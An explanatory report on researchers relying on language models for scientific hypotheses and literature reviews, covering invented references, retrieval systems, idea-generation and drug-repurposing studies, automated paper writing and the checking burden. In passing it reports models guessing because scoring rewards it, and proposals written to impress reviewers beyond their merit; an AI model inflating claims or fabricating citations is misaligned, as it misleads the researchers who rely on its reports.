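# Overreliance on language models for scientific hypotheses: effects on thinking, credit and copyright

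## What does it mean to rely on a language model for hypotheses?

A scientific hypothesis is a tentative explanation or prediction that an observation or experiment could prove wrong. Researchers have usually formed hypotheses by reading, arguing with colleagues and noticing unexpected results. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many have also turned to large language models, the software behind such chatbots. They use the models for hypothesis generation and for literature synthesis, which means combining the findings of many papers into one account of what is known.

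Relying on a language model for hypotheses raises three concerns. The first is its effect on thinking. Researchers may accept weak ideas without enough scrutiny, lose the skill of producing and judging their own, or all pursue the same questions. The second is fairness and credit, because a model's suggestion may draw on someone's work without citing it. The third is copyright. Developers train models on scholarly papers, search tools also copy papers, and it is not obvious when either needs the copyright owner's permission.

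### Before ChatGPT

Researchers have long wanted computers to help them find hypotheses in the literature. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while another reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold. He connected the two and suggested fish oil as a treatment. Alkan, Sourav and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery*, trace the research from Swanson's work to ARROWSMITH, a 1998 program that searches for terms linking two separate bodies of papers, and to later systems that mine biomedical abstracts for hidden connections. These programs typically produced a link between concepts, and the researcher had to work out what it might mean. A language model returns finished paragraphs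 with reasons and references, and that fluency changed the debate about relying on computers for hypotheses. In 2023 lawyers filed a court brief citing six cases that a model had made up. By February 2026 Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, had listed both overreliance and deskilling as ethical problems for science. Rogers, Augenstein and Sinatra, in the abstract of a conference panel, *The Age of LLMs*, ask where assistance ends and intellectual contribution begins.

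### What a language model does

A language model computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is, usually one word or piece of a word at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build one. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, which is made of layers of simple, connected calculating units. Whenever the network's output is off, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of these connections, called weights. In post-training, people or automatic checks score the model's answers, and further adjustments make high-scoring answers more likely. The product that a researcher opens is a system that combines one or more models with a chat window, filters and often a search tool. Two hypothesis tools can therefore use the same model and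 still find quite different papers.

A language model's weights store patterns rather than a catalogue of papers, and patterns capture some facts better than others. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains the resulting errors mathematically. Producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from false ones, and the paper shows that a freshly pre-trained model's rate of false output is, roughly, at least twice its error rate when sorting statements into true and false. Arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, have no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. The sample size of a little-read field study is plausibly the same kind of fact.

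Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

The common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and then writes an answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words and converted each into a long list of numbers, so that a question and the passages likely to answer it would have similar lists. For each question, the system picked the five or ten best-matching passages, paired each with the question, and had a language model compute likely answers, giving more weight to the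 better matches. Simpler designs give the model all the passages at once.

With retrieval, developers can update the document collection without retraining the model, and readers can check its output against the retrieved passages. Retrieval also improved accuracy. When human judges compared quiz questions written with and without retrieval, they found the version with retrieval more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the version without it in 7.1%. But the model still draws on its weights. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. In a literature review, a sentence may therefore not have come from the paper cited beside it.

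### From a question to a proposal

Suppose an ecologist wants to know why blackbirds in a city centre start singing earlier in the morning than blackbirds in the woods nearby. The steps and numbers below come from a system that Si, Yang and Hashimoto built for research on language models and described in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024).

The ecologist types in the question and the study's limits: one spring of fieldwork, only sound recorders, and no catching birds. The model turns this into searches of a database of papers. It can search by keyword ("urban birdsong dawn"), look up a specific paper, or retrieve that paper's reference list, and it chooses each search based on earlier results. Si and colleagues stopped at 120 papers. The model then scored each paper from 1 to 10 for relevance, for whether it reported experiments, and for how likely it was to inspire new projects.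 An ecologist who sees only the final ideas doesn't learn which papers were excluded at this stage.

Si and colleagues next had the model write 4,000 short ideas on each topic, because they expected only a few to be good. Each request contained the titles and abstracts of ten papers drawn at random from the top of the list, some worked examples of good ideas, and the titles of ideas already written, with an instruction not to repeat them. In the blackbird example, the ideas might include street lighting, traffic noise, warmer nights, and people putting out seed earlier.

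The model repeated ideas despite the instruction. "Street lamps bring forward the start of song" and "artificial light at night advances the dawn chorus", for example, express the same idea. To remove such repeats, the system converts each idea into numbers, much as in retrieval, and discards any idea too similar to another. In Si and colleagues' runs, about 200 of 4,000 ideas, or about 5%, remained. The model then expands each remaining idea into a full proposal, following a template with a title, problem, motivation, method, step-by-step plan, example cases and a fallback plan.

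A model also ranks the proposals. Si and colleagues found that models were poor at giving a research paper an absolute score but better at choosing between two. Given one accepted and one rejected paper from a machine-learning conference, the best model they tried picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That model dates from mid-2024 and has long since been superseded. They therefore had the model compare proposals in a five-round tournament, which paired proposals with similar records and gave a point for each win. To check the model's choices, one of the researchers also picked the 49 best ideas by hand. Only 17 of them were also among the model's picks.

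The ecologist finally receives the top-ranked proposals. One might be that city blackbirds sing early to be heard before the rush hour, so they should start later on Sundays, when traffic builds up later. Street lamps burn on Sundays too, so the lighting explanation predicts no such difference, which makes this a neat test. But the template has no field for an objection that an experienced ornithologist might raise. A bird could set its habits over weeks rather than day by day, in which case an unchanged Sunday chorus would prove little.

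Other systems rearrange these parts. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Co-Scientist, which adds rounds of criticism and revision to the tournament and lets a scientist step in along the way. A few systems draw mainly on physical simulations instead of the literature. According to *DN-Hypo-Pipeline* (2026), a weakness of nearly all the methods is that their proposals are limited more by the chosen format than by any scientific standard, such as whether the idea could be proved wrong.

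### Who chooses, and who checks

The ecologist could rely on the same model less than this, or more. In *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) sort the uses by how the work is divided between person and machine. As an assistant, the model finds and summarises papers on birdsong, while the ecologist sets every goal and verifies every result. As a collaborator, it suggests explanations, and the ecologist filters them and decides which to test. In the role they call "scientist", the model is an agent, meaning that it has tools and is free to act on its own plans. It picks the hypothesis, tests it (usually in software or an automated laboratory) and writes up the result with little human direction. They also add a fourth role, evaluator, for models that judge other output, like the one that ranked the blackbird ideas.

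The labels describe uses, so the same model can be an assistant for one request and a collaborator for the next. The shift is easy to miss because a request to summarise what is known about dawn song leads naturally to a request for what is missing. Each use needs different checks. Zhang and colleagues associate assistants with invented references and unsupported summaries, collaborators with ideas that are more novel but less grounded in fact, and autonomous systems with early mistakes that compound through later steps. Someone who checks the references carefully but accepts the model's judgement of which idea is best has guarded only against the errors associated with assistants.

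### Trust and accuracy

Overreliance means accepting or depending on a model's output more than its accuracy in that task warrants. Hours of use therefore do not measure it. An ecologist who consults a search tool forty times a day, and whose spot checks keep coming out right, relies on it heavily but reasonably. A colleague who uses it once and copies a false reference into a grant application has overrelied on it.

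Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. The two usually go together, but a researcher can distrust a summary and still use it to meet a deadline. In 1997 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used "misuse" for relying too much on automation and "disuse" for relying too little. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines underreliance as rejecting correct output, which can do as much harm as overreliance. An ecologist makes this mistake if she rejects a sound hypothesis because a language model produced it, then spends the spring testing a worse one.

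Defining overreliance as accepting wrong answers doesn't fit hypotheses well, because nobody yet knows whether a hypothesis like the rush-hour explanation is true, and even a false one can be worth a season's work. But the claims that accompany it can already be wrong, including the claim that no one has tried this before, the summary of earlier studies, and the judgement that this idea is better than the 200 or so others. An ecologist who takes the top idea and reads no further depends on a ranking method that, in Si and colleagues' test, chose wrongly in more than a quarter of pairs of machine-learning papers. The error rate for birdsong could be higher or lower.

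### Load, offloading and deskilling

Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory, which holds the small amount of information a person is thinking about at the moment. Kirschner, Sweller and colleagues (2018) illustrate it with French in *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory*. Learning a list of fifty words may be tedious, but the load is low because each word can be learned separately, such as *chat* without *chien*. Writing a sentence with those words demands more of working memory because genders, articles and verbs all have to agree at once. A fluent speaker recalls the whole pattern as a single piece, so the same sentence takes up less of their working memory than a novice's.

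Cognitive load can be intrinsic, meaning it comes from the material itself, or extraneous, meaning it comes from how someone presents the material. In the blackbird problem, the intrinsic load is holding light, noise, warmth and food in mind together and asking which observation would tell them apart. Extracting the same facts from forty badly formatted files is extraneous load, and the ecologist loses little by not having to do it.

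Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to an outside aid, which can reduce a person's cognitive load. Risko and Gilbert, in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), give the example of setting a phone reminder for an appointment. The phone stores the information, which frees working memory for other things, as *Consequences of cognitive offloading* describes. Offloading does not always lower the total load, though, because the person may then have to check what the aid produced.

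Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. It happens over time, and *Brainrot* (2026) treats it as a matter of degree, with no fixed point at which the skill is gone. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026), which discusses doctors, distinguishes deskilling from never-skilling, in which the skill never forms, and from mis-skilling, in which people absorb the machine's errors into their own later reasoning. A professor who stops devising experiments risks deskilling, while a first-year doctoral student who has never devised one risks never-skilling.

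Writers on the subject sometimes conflate these ideas. Resnik and colleagues, for instance, give "cognitive offloading" as another name for deskilling. But the ecologist could let software format bibliographies for thirty years without becoming a worse ecologist. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Designing Against Deskilling* that offloading is harmful when people hand over the work that builds the skill. They also point out that correct help can deprive people of practice just as faulty help can. So a tool that was never wrong would not mislead the ecologist, but might still leave the ecologist unable to think up a test without it. Accepting a single false reference, by contrast, is overreliance without any loss of skill.

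Both problems are present in what Greengrass calls metacognitive offloading, where a person stops judging independently whether the machine's reasoning is adequate. Checking is a skill, and people who give it up have fewer chances to notice when they trust the tool more than its accuracy warrants. Earlier aids stored information and did calculations, but users still composed their own thoughts. Generative models can do that too, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) leaves open whether this makes their effects different in kind from those of the calculator.

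## How good are the summaries and hypotheses that models produce?

Whether an ecologist relies too much on a model depends on how often it is right, and that varies greatly with the task. A model with a good search tool can write literature summaries that scientists like about as much as those by experts, but models without one still invent references. Models' hypotheses look original to specialists, and some have worked in laboratory tests. However, those tests were small, and scientists often chose which of the model's ideas to try.

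### Summaries at their best

One reason to automate literature synthesis is that there is so much to read. A researcher who reads one paper every working day finishes about 250 a year. OpenScholar, a free system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, searches 45 million open-access papers. Asai, He, Shao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models*. The system retrieves passages on the question, drafts an answer, critiques the draft, searches again if it finds a gap, and revises.

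Researchers tested OpenScholar, an AI model that synthesizes scientific research, on a new collection of nearly 3,000 questions from experts. A small version of the model beat GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then in wide use, by 6.1% on correctness. The University of Washington's news release *In a study AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) reports that OpenScholar cited sources as accurately as human experts did. GPT-4o fabricated 78–90% of its research citations. Sixteen scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers to those of subject experts 51% of the time.

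An even split with specialists is a strong result, and someone entering a new field could reasonably start from such a summary. But the 51% measures preference, and a reader can prefer a clear, well-organised answer that gets a sample size wrong. Asai and colleagues stress, according to Nature Asia's press summary (2026), that such systems can't fully automate literature synthesis. One reason is that they can search only part of the evidence. Gottweis and colleagues warn that Co-Scientist, which also depends on open-access papers, may miss important work behind paywalls and has access to few negative results, because scientists seldom publish them.

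### Invented references

Many researchers ask chatbots for references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without searching the web. The models invented a paper in 55.4% of 24,518 answers and gave a reference that was right in every detail in 14.9%. The five models released in 2026 did better, inventing a paper in 35.3% of their answers and getting every detail right in 31.8%.

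The remaining errors are harder to spot than an invented title. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time, but the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. Typically the model got the first author right and made up the others. Someone who clicked the link would find the right paper and might not check the names.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references. Only one other model declined at all often. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage models from declining.

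These rates may be higher than researchers would see in ordinary use. Topaz and colleagues' prompt demanded a complete reference, and 50 of the 69 passages came from papers that had printed an invented reference in that place. In this test GPT-4o named a real paper with a working identifier 47.1% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a fabrication rate of 78–90% unless the rate depends heavily on the task.

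Far fewer invented references end up in papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for titles that match nothing in the main databases. Some titles failed to match even before ChatGPT, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they counted only the rise above that earlier level. They estimate that four collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. In August 2025, invented references made up 0.27% of references in a sample of journal articles and 1.91% in SSRN, a repository of mainly social-science preprints (papers posted before peer review).

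Most authors, then, either check the references a model gives them or get their references elsewhere. Those who don't check can't count on journals to do it. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions. They also found that invented references are spread across many papers whose references are mostly real, so readers can't avoid them by ignoring a few obviously bad papers.

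### Real sources, wrong claims

Web search reduces the number of references that models invent but doesn't eliminate them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten search-equipped systems cited. Depending on the system, 3–13% of the addresses led nowhere and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. "Deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their addresses, against 4.8% for models that searched once. Among these agents, Google's invented 13.3% and OpenAI's 3.5%.

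Dead web addresses in models' answers are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests whether an address works, and the share of dead addresses fell below 1%.

These programs cannot tell whether a page supports the sentence that cites it. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compares research reports from 14 models on three measures: whether the links work, whether the pages are relevant, and whether the cited claims are accurate. The models did well on links and relevance. Accuracy was the weakest measure for every company's models, and it fell as the models searched more deeply, while the links looked as good as before. A researcher who opens a few links to check that they lead to relevant pages is therefore testing what the models already do well.

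Summaries can also overgeneralise a finding even when they draw on the right paper. For example, a trial may find that a drug lowered blood pressure in its 60 patients, while the summary says that the drug lowers blood pressure. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models broadened the findings even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written summaries of the same research.

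For someone looking for a hypothesis, an overgeneralized summary may do more harm than a false reference. If a model summarizes a study of blackbirds in one city as "urban birds sing earlier", an ecologist won't think to ask whether other cities and species show the same pattern, because the question seems already answered.

### Ideas judged on paper

Si and colleagues built the system behind the blackbird example to compare a model's ideas with those of experts. They recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Forty-nine of them wrote one idea each, and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing where they came from (some did both). A model rewrote every idea in the same style so that the writing would not reveal who or what had produced it. On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 for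 novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84. They rated the model's ideas slightly lower for feasibility.

This was the first large, blind comparison of its kind, and the difference held up under several statistical tests. But the study dates from 2024 and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June. All the topics were about ways of prompting language models, where an experiment needs little more than a computer. The experts had ten days to write an idea and received $300 for it, and some may have kept their best ideas for themselves.

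The model also produced fewer new ideas than its average novelty score suggests, since only about 200 of its 4,000 short ideas on each topic were distinct. Reviewers can only judge whether an idea is new relative to the papers they know, so a high novelty score does not rule out that the model borrowed the idea without credit.

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the earlier study. The researchers were randomly assigned one idea each, with 24 getting one of the model's and 19 getting an expert's. They spent an average of about 103 hours each writing the code, running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of dataset but not the central method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the projects blind. The table gives the average scores for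 the same ideas as proposals and as finished projects.

| Measure (1–10) | Experts' ideas, proposal | Experts' ideas, project | Model's ideas, proposal | Model's ideas, project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than those for the experts' ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas also finished lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could easily be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the model's lead disappeared, but not that the experts had better ideas.

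The drop in effectiveness is the easiest to explain. Reviewers of a proposal can judge only whether the method sounds likely to work, while reviewers of a finished project can see its results. The project reviewers also considered more aspects of the work and found weaknesses that were not apparent in the proposals.

The fall in novelty is stranger, because the central method had not changed. The most likely explanation is that the first score partly measured how new the proposal sounded. Post-training rewards text that people rate highly, so a model may well write proposals that impress reviewers more than the underlying ideas deserve. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, found something similar with 26 pairs of ideas, each made up of an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. A judge shown only the text preferred the untested version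 in ten pairs, and access to related papers did not prevent this.

The model's ideas seem to have been carried out about as well as the experts' ideas. Reviewers rated the quality of the code equally in both groups and thought both had followed the original ideas about equally well, although people spent less time on the model's ideas (94 hours on average, against 113 for the experts').

The projects used ideas from the same mid-2024 model, and newer models may well have better ideas. Newer models' proposals are probably also better written, so reviewers reading them would still have trouble telling how much the ideas themselves had improved.

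### Drugs tested on cells

Biologists have tested model-written hypotheses in the laboratory, most of them about whether an existing drug might treat another disease. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 for pairs of affordable drugs that would together harm a breast cancer cell line and spare a non-cancerous breast cell line. It proposed 12 pairs of drugs for other conditions, such as alcoholism or high cholesterol. The researchers found none of the combinations in the cancer literature.

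The researchers computed a synergy score for each pair, which is positive when two drugs together have a greater effect than the better one alone. Three of the 12 pairs scored higher than both positive controls, established cancer-drug combinations that were expected to work. The researchers then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for more pairs. Three of four new pairs had positive scores. Three of the original pairs also stayed positive when the researchers retested them.

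However, GPT-4 had chosen the controls as well as the candidates, and the controls were easy to beat. One scored 1.02 and the other −2.59, so by this measure the second cancer combination did worse than its better drug alone. The highest-scoring pair in the first round, the antifungal itraconazole with the blood-pressure drug atenolol, was not retested. The study also didn't test random pairs of similar drugs, which would have helped in judging the scores because 12 of the 18 drugs GPT-4 had picked were toxic to the cancer cells by themselves.

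GPT-4 suggested that cimetidine, an antacid, would help by reducing gastric acid, and that furosemide, a diuretic, would help by reducing sodium reabsorption in the kidney. But the drugs were tested on cells in a dish, which have no stomach or kidneys. The cimetidine pair failed, while the furosemide pair got a positive score. This kind of laboratory test checks the prediction but not the reasoning behind it, so a researcher who accepts the explanation along with the successful drug is accepting an untested claim.

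Google's Co-Scientist has had more extensive tests. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, Gottweis and colleagues gave oncologists its 30 top-ranked drug candidates, and the oncologists chose five to test. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. One of these, the melanoma drug binimetinib, was potent against three of the four leukaemia cell lines and much less potent against a non-cancerous line. But it had already shown limited effect on its own in a trial with heavily treated leukaemia patients. Co-Scientist suggested trying it earlier in treatment.

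The researchers then asked for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against this cancer and gave the system no expert feedback. Experts selected the top three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of one leukaemia line at 10 nanomolar, while halving the growth of the non-cancerous line took 180 nanomolar. That 18-fold difference is encouraging, but two of the other leukaemia lines required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, and doses that high would have harmed the non-cancerous cells more than the leukaemia cells.

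*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's drug targets with a scientist's for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Co-Scientist, then running on Google's Gemini 2.0, suggested three proteins to target among those that control how cells read their genes. One of the scientists chose two more after reading the literature. In organoids, which are small laboratory-grown models of an organ, drugs against two of the model's three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells, while neither of the scientist's choices worked.

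The result only slightly favours the model. The model proposed three targets and the scientist two, and both successes were the model's, but a random split of the five targets would produce that result three times in ten. Ding and colleagues had also already proposed one of the two successful targets in 2015, in *BRD4 is a novel therapeutic target for liver fibrosis*.

In a third test, microbiologists asked Co-Scientist how a certain kind of mobile DNA, which can carry antibiotic-resistance genes, spreads between species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but had not yet published it. Within two days, the system ranked their explanation first, which was that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses. This is the most impressive of the results because the hypothesis explains a mechanism rather than only matching a drug to a disease. But the test covered only one question, which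 is too few to estimate a success rate.

Gottweis and colleagues also asked biomedical experts to rank the output of four systems on 11 research problems. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give an average of 2.5.

A second system, Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, also analyses experimental results and uses them to suggest the next experiment. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes how researchers applied it to dry macular degeneration, an eye disease that damages central vision. Robin suggested helping the retina's support cells clear away debris. After the first experiments, it recommended measuring which genes a test compound switched on, and it later proposed two further drugs, ripasudil and KL001. In cells treated with ripasudil, researchers found raised activity in a gene involved in moving fats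 out of cells, as they had with the first compound. This is a clue to how the treatment might work, but no patient has yet benefited from it.

Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) calls most of the hypotheses in the Co-Scientist and Robin papers "largely straightforward", since they simply propose that a given drug will work for a given disease. They are useful, and the success rates are good enough to justify trying a model's suggestions when a test takes days. But the rates measure how well scientists and models do together. When oncologists pick five of 30 candidates and three succeed, the result reflects the oncologists' judgement as well as the model's suggestions, and nobody knows how the other 25 would have done.

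### A system that writes the whole paper

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that makes most of the choices humans would otherwise make in a research project. It works within machine learning, where every experiment can run on a computer. The system proposes ideas, searches a database of papers and discards any idea too close to existing work. It writes the experiment code, runs several versions in parallel, repairs those that crash and continues from the most promising. It then writes up the results as a conference paper, searches for papers to cite and sends the finished paper to an automated reviewer. The version that Lu and colleagues tested used OpenAI's o3 for ideas and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for code, both released in 2025.

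With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as planned. The paper reported a negative result, which suited the workshop's focus on ideas that had failed.

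One of three fully machine-written papers passed peer review at a workshop, which was a milestone. However, the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two of three typical papers would have been accepted. People also picked the most promising output at each stage, although they did not edit it. The team judged that none of the three papers would have met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32%. Lu and colleagues list the common faults as underdeveloped ideas, code that did not implement the idea correctly, weak methods and inaccurate citations.

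They also found that the papers improved steadily as newer models replaced older ones, which is good evidence that these faults aren't permanent. However, the scores came from the automated reviewer, which is lenient. On papers from 2025, it agreed with the conference's decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with one another, but it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected. The equivalent figure in an earlier experiment with human reviewers was 17%. The human reviewers erred towards rejecting good papers instead. The automated reviewer is therefore not much help to a researcher who wants to know which ideas to drop.

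### Why mathematics is different

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). No laboratory result comes close to this scale. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*).

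The model made progress on about 9% of the problems, a lower rate than in any of the drug tests. The low rate hardly matters in mathematics, because discarding a failed proof can take almost no effort. The Xena Project (2026) notes in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. Lean is a language for writing proofs so precisely that a small program can confirm that each step follows from the ones before. If the program accepts the whole proof, the theorem is true. A mathematician still has to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one people wanted to prove, but doesn't have to follow the argument to know that it is correct.

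People need to check the other manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that formal checks are designed to catch.

At the execution study's 103 hours per idea, testing 4,000 ideas would take 412,000 hours, or about 200 years of full-time work for one person. That is too much work for a 9% success rate. Researchers therefore have to choose a few ideas to test by judging the written proposals, and the model's ideas looked better at that stage than they turned out to be.

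Laboratory tests are also uncertain. Suppose that 90 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and that an experiment correctly supports 80% of the true ones and wrongly supports 5% of the false ones. Then 72 true hypotheses pass, along with about 46 false ones, so nearly four in ten of the apparent discoveries are wrong. Producing more hypotheses of the same quality increases both numbers proportionally. Practically no false results pass a formal proof check, however, so more attempts can yield more theorems without adding errors.

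Robots can lower the cost of an experiment. Ross King, one of the researchers on the breast cancer study, had earlier helped to build a "Robot Scientist" that identified the functions of yeast genes by itself, according to *The more you automate, the less you see*. But robots don't make cells grow faster, and automation doesn't settle what a result means. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2026) points to "hidden variables" that chemists don't control and may not know about, such as seasonal changes in the laboratory's air. Chemists also rely on practical knowledge that they can't easily put into words. An experiment can therefore fail even though the hypothesis is right, or succeed for an unrelated reason. Unlike a proved theorem, a sound result in cells still needs further trials, because it may not hold in a patient, where the drug has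 to reach the tumour and other organs may react to it.

Easy checking also helps developers improve the models. Alampara and colleagues explain that developers can use models to generate new training examples, but that confirming these are valid is laborious unless a computer can do it. Computers can check proofs in mathematics, and developers have used such proofs to make models better at the subject. Chemistry has no equivalent, and the available data contain few failed experiments from which a model could learn what doesn't work.

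Some research outside mathematics has part of this advantage. A programmer can run a faster algorithm and time it, and a drug screen takes only a few days, so researchers can make dozens of attempts. Field ecology has little of it. The ecologist can test perhaps one or two of the 200 blackbird ideas in a spring of fieldwork, so she would most likely get no results at the success rate that gave OpenAI hundreds.

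## Does the model reduce a researcher's mental work or move it to checking?

A language model does much of the searching, remembering and drafting that goes into a hypothesis, but the researcher then has to check sources, compare many plausible ideas and judge claims from unfamiliar fields. Scientists say they still save several hours a week overall. It is less clear whether they check well enough, because people tend to trust a machine that is usually right and to treat fluent writing as evidence that a claim is true.

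### Less searching, more judging

Without a model, the ecologist with the early-singing blackbirds would spend days finding papers on dawn song. While reading about street lamps, she would have to remember what another paper found about traffic noise, and whether both had studied the same species. A model finds the papers in minutes and puts their findings in a table, so she no longer has to hold them all in working memory. It also writes the first draft of her proposal. Most of the work it takes over is extraneous load, but some of that effort was useful. If she wrote the paragraph on street lamps herself, she would soon notice that she didn't know how bright the lamps were, which is easy to miss when she reads a finished paragraph.

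She now has to check whether each cited paper exists, whether it contains the finding and whether the finding applies to her birds. For the last two checks, she has to read the paper, which is the work she had hoped to avoid. She also has about 200 ideas to compare. At ten minutes each, that would take 33 hours, and she would have to apply the same standard to all of them.

Judging claims outside one's own field is the hardest of the new tasks. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper on poetry and environmental change. The summary included a claim that poetry improves memory by 27%. The study had not looked at memory, and Illingworth knew this only because he had written it. A reader from another field would have had no reason to doubt the figure, yet help with other fields is one of the attractions of these tools.

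Even specialists can have a lot to check after using AI. An AI system wrote nearly all of *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), a paper about a method for training neural networks. The researchers then manually checked the theorem statements, the links between proofs, the numerical summaries, the experiment logs and the claims of novelty. Many researchers feel unprepared for this checking. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools but only 27% believed they had adequate training in them.

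### Seven hours saved, and a longer queue

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. Not all of these savings come from language models, because many of the scientists also used specialised programs, such as those that predict protein shapes.

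Checking AI output uses up part of the time that AI saves. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Codreanu, interviewed by Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, calls this a "verification tax". Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the highest share of their saved time on checking, because checking an idea in those fields can mean testing it in a laboratory.

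About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. These answers suggest that AI reduces the total work of producing an idea but leaves more ideas untested. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) names validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

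Codreanu told Gamble that the survey did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. A laboratory with a longer backlog may choose better ideas because it has more options, but scientists with long lists of weak ideas could have given the same survey answers.

### What self-reports cannot show

A scientist who says that AI saves seven hours is comparing a real week with an imagined one, and people are bad at such comparisons. In 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues tested this by randomly allowing or forbidding AI on tasks that 16 experienced programmers had to do anyway. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards estimated that it had made them about 20% faster. Programming tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but the misjudgement is still a reason to doubt anyone's estimate of their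 own time savings.

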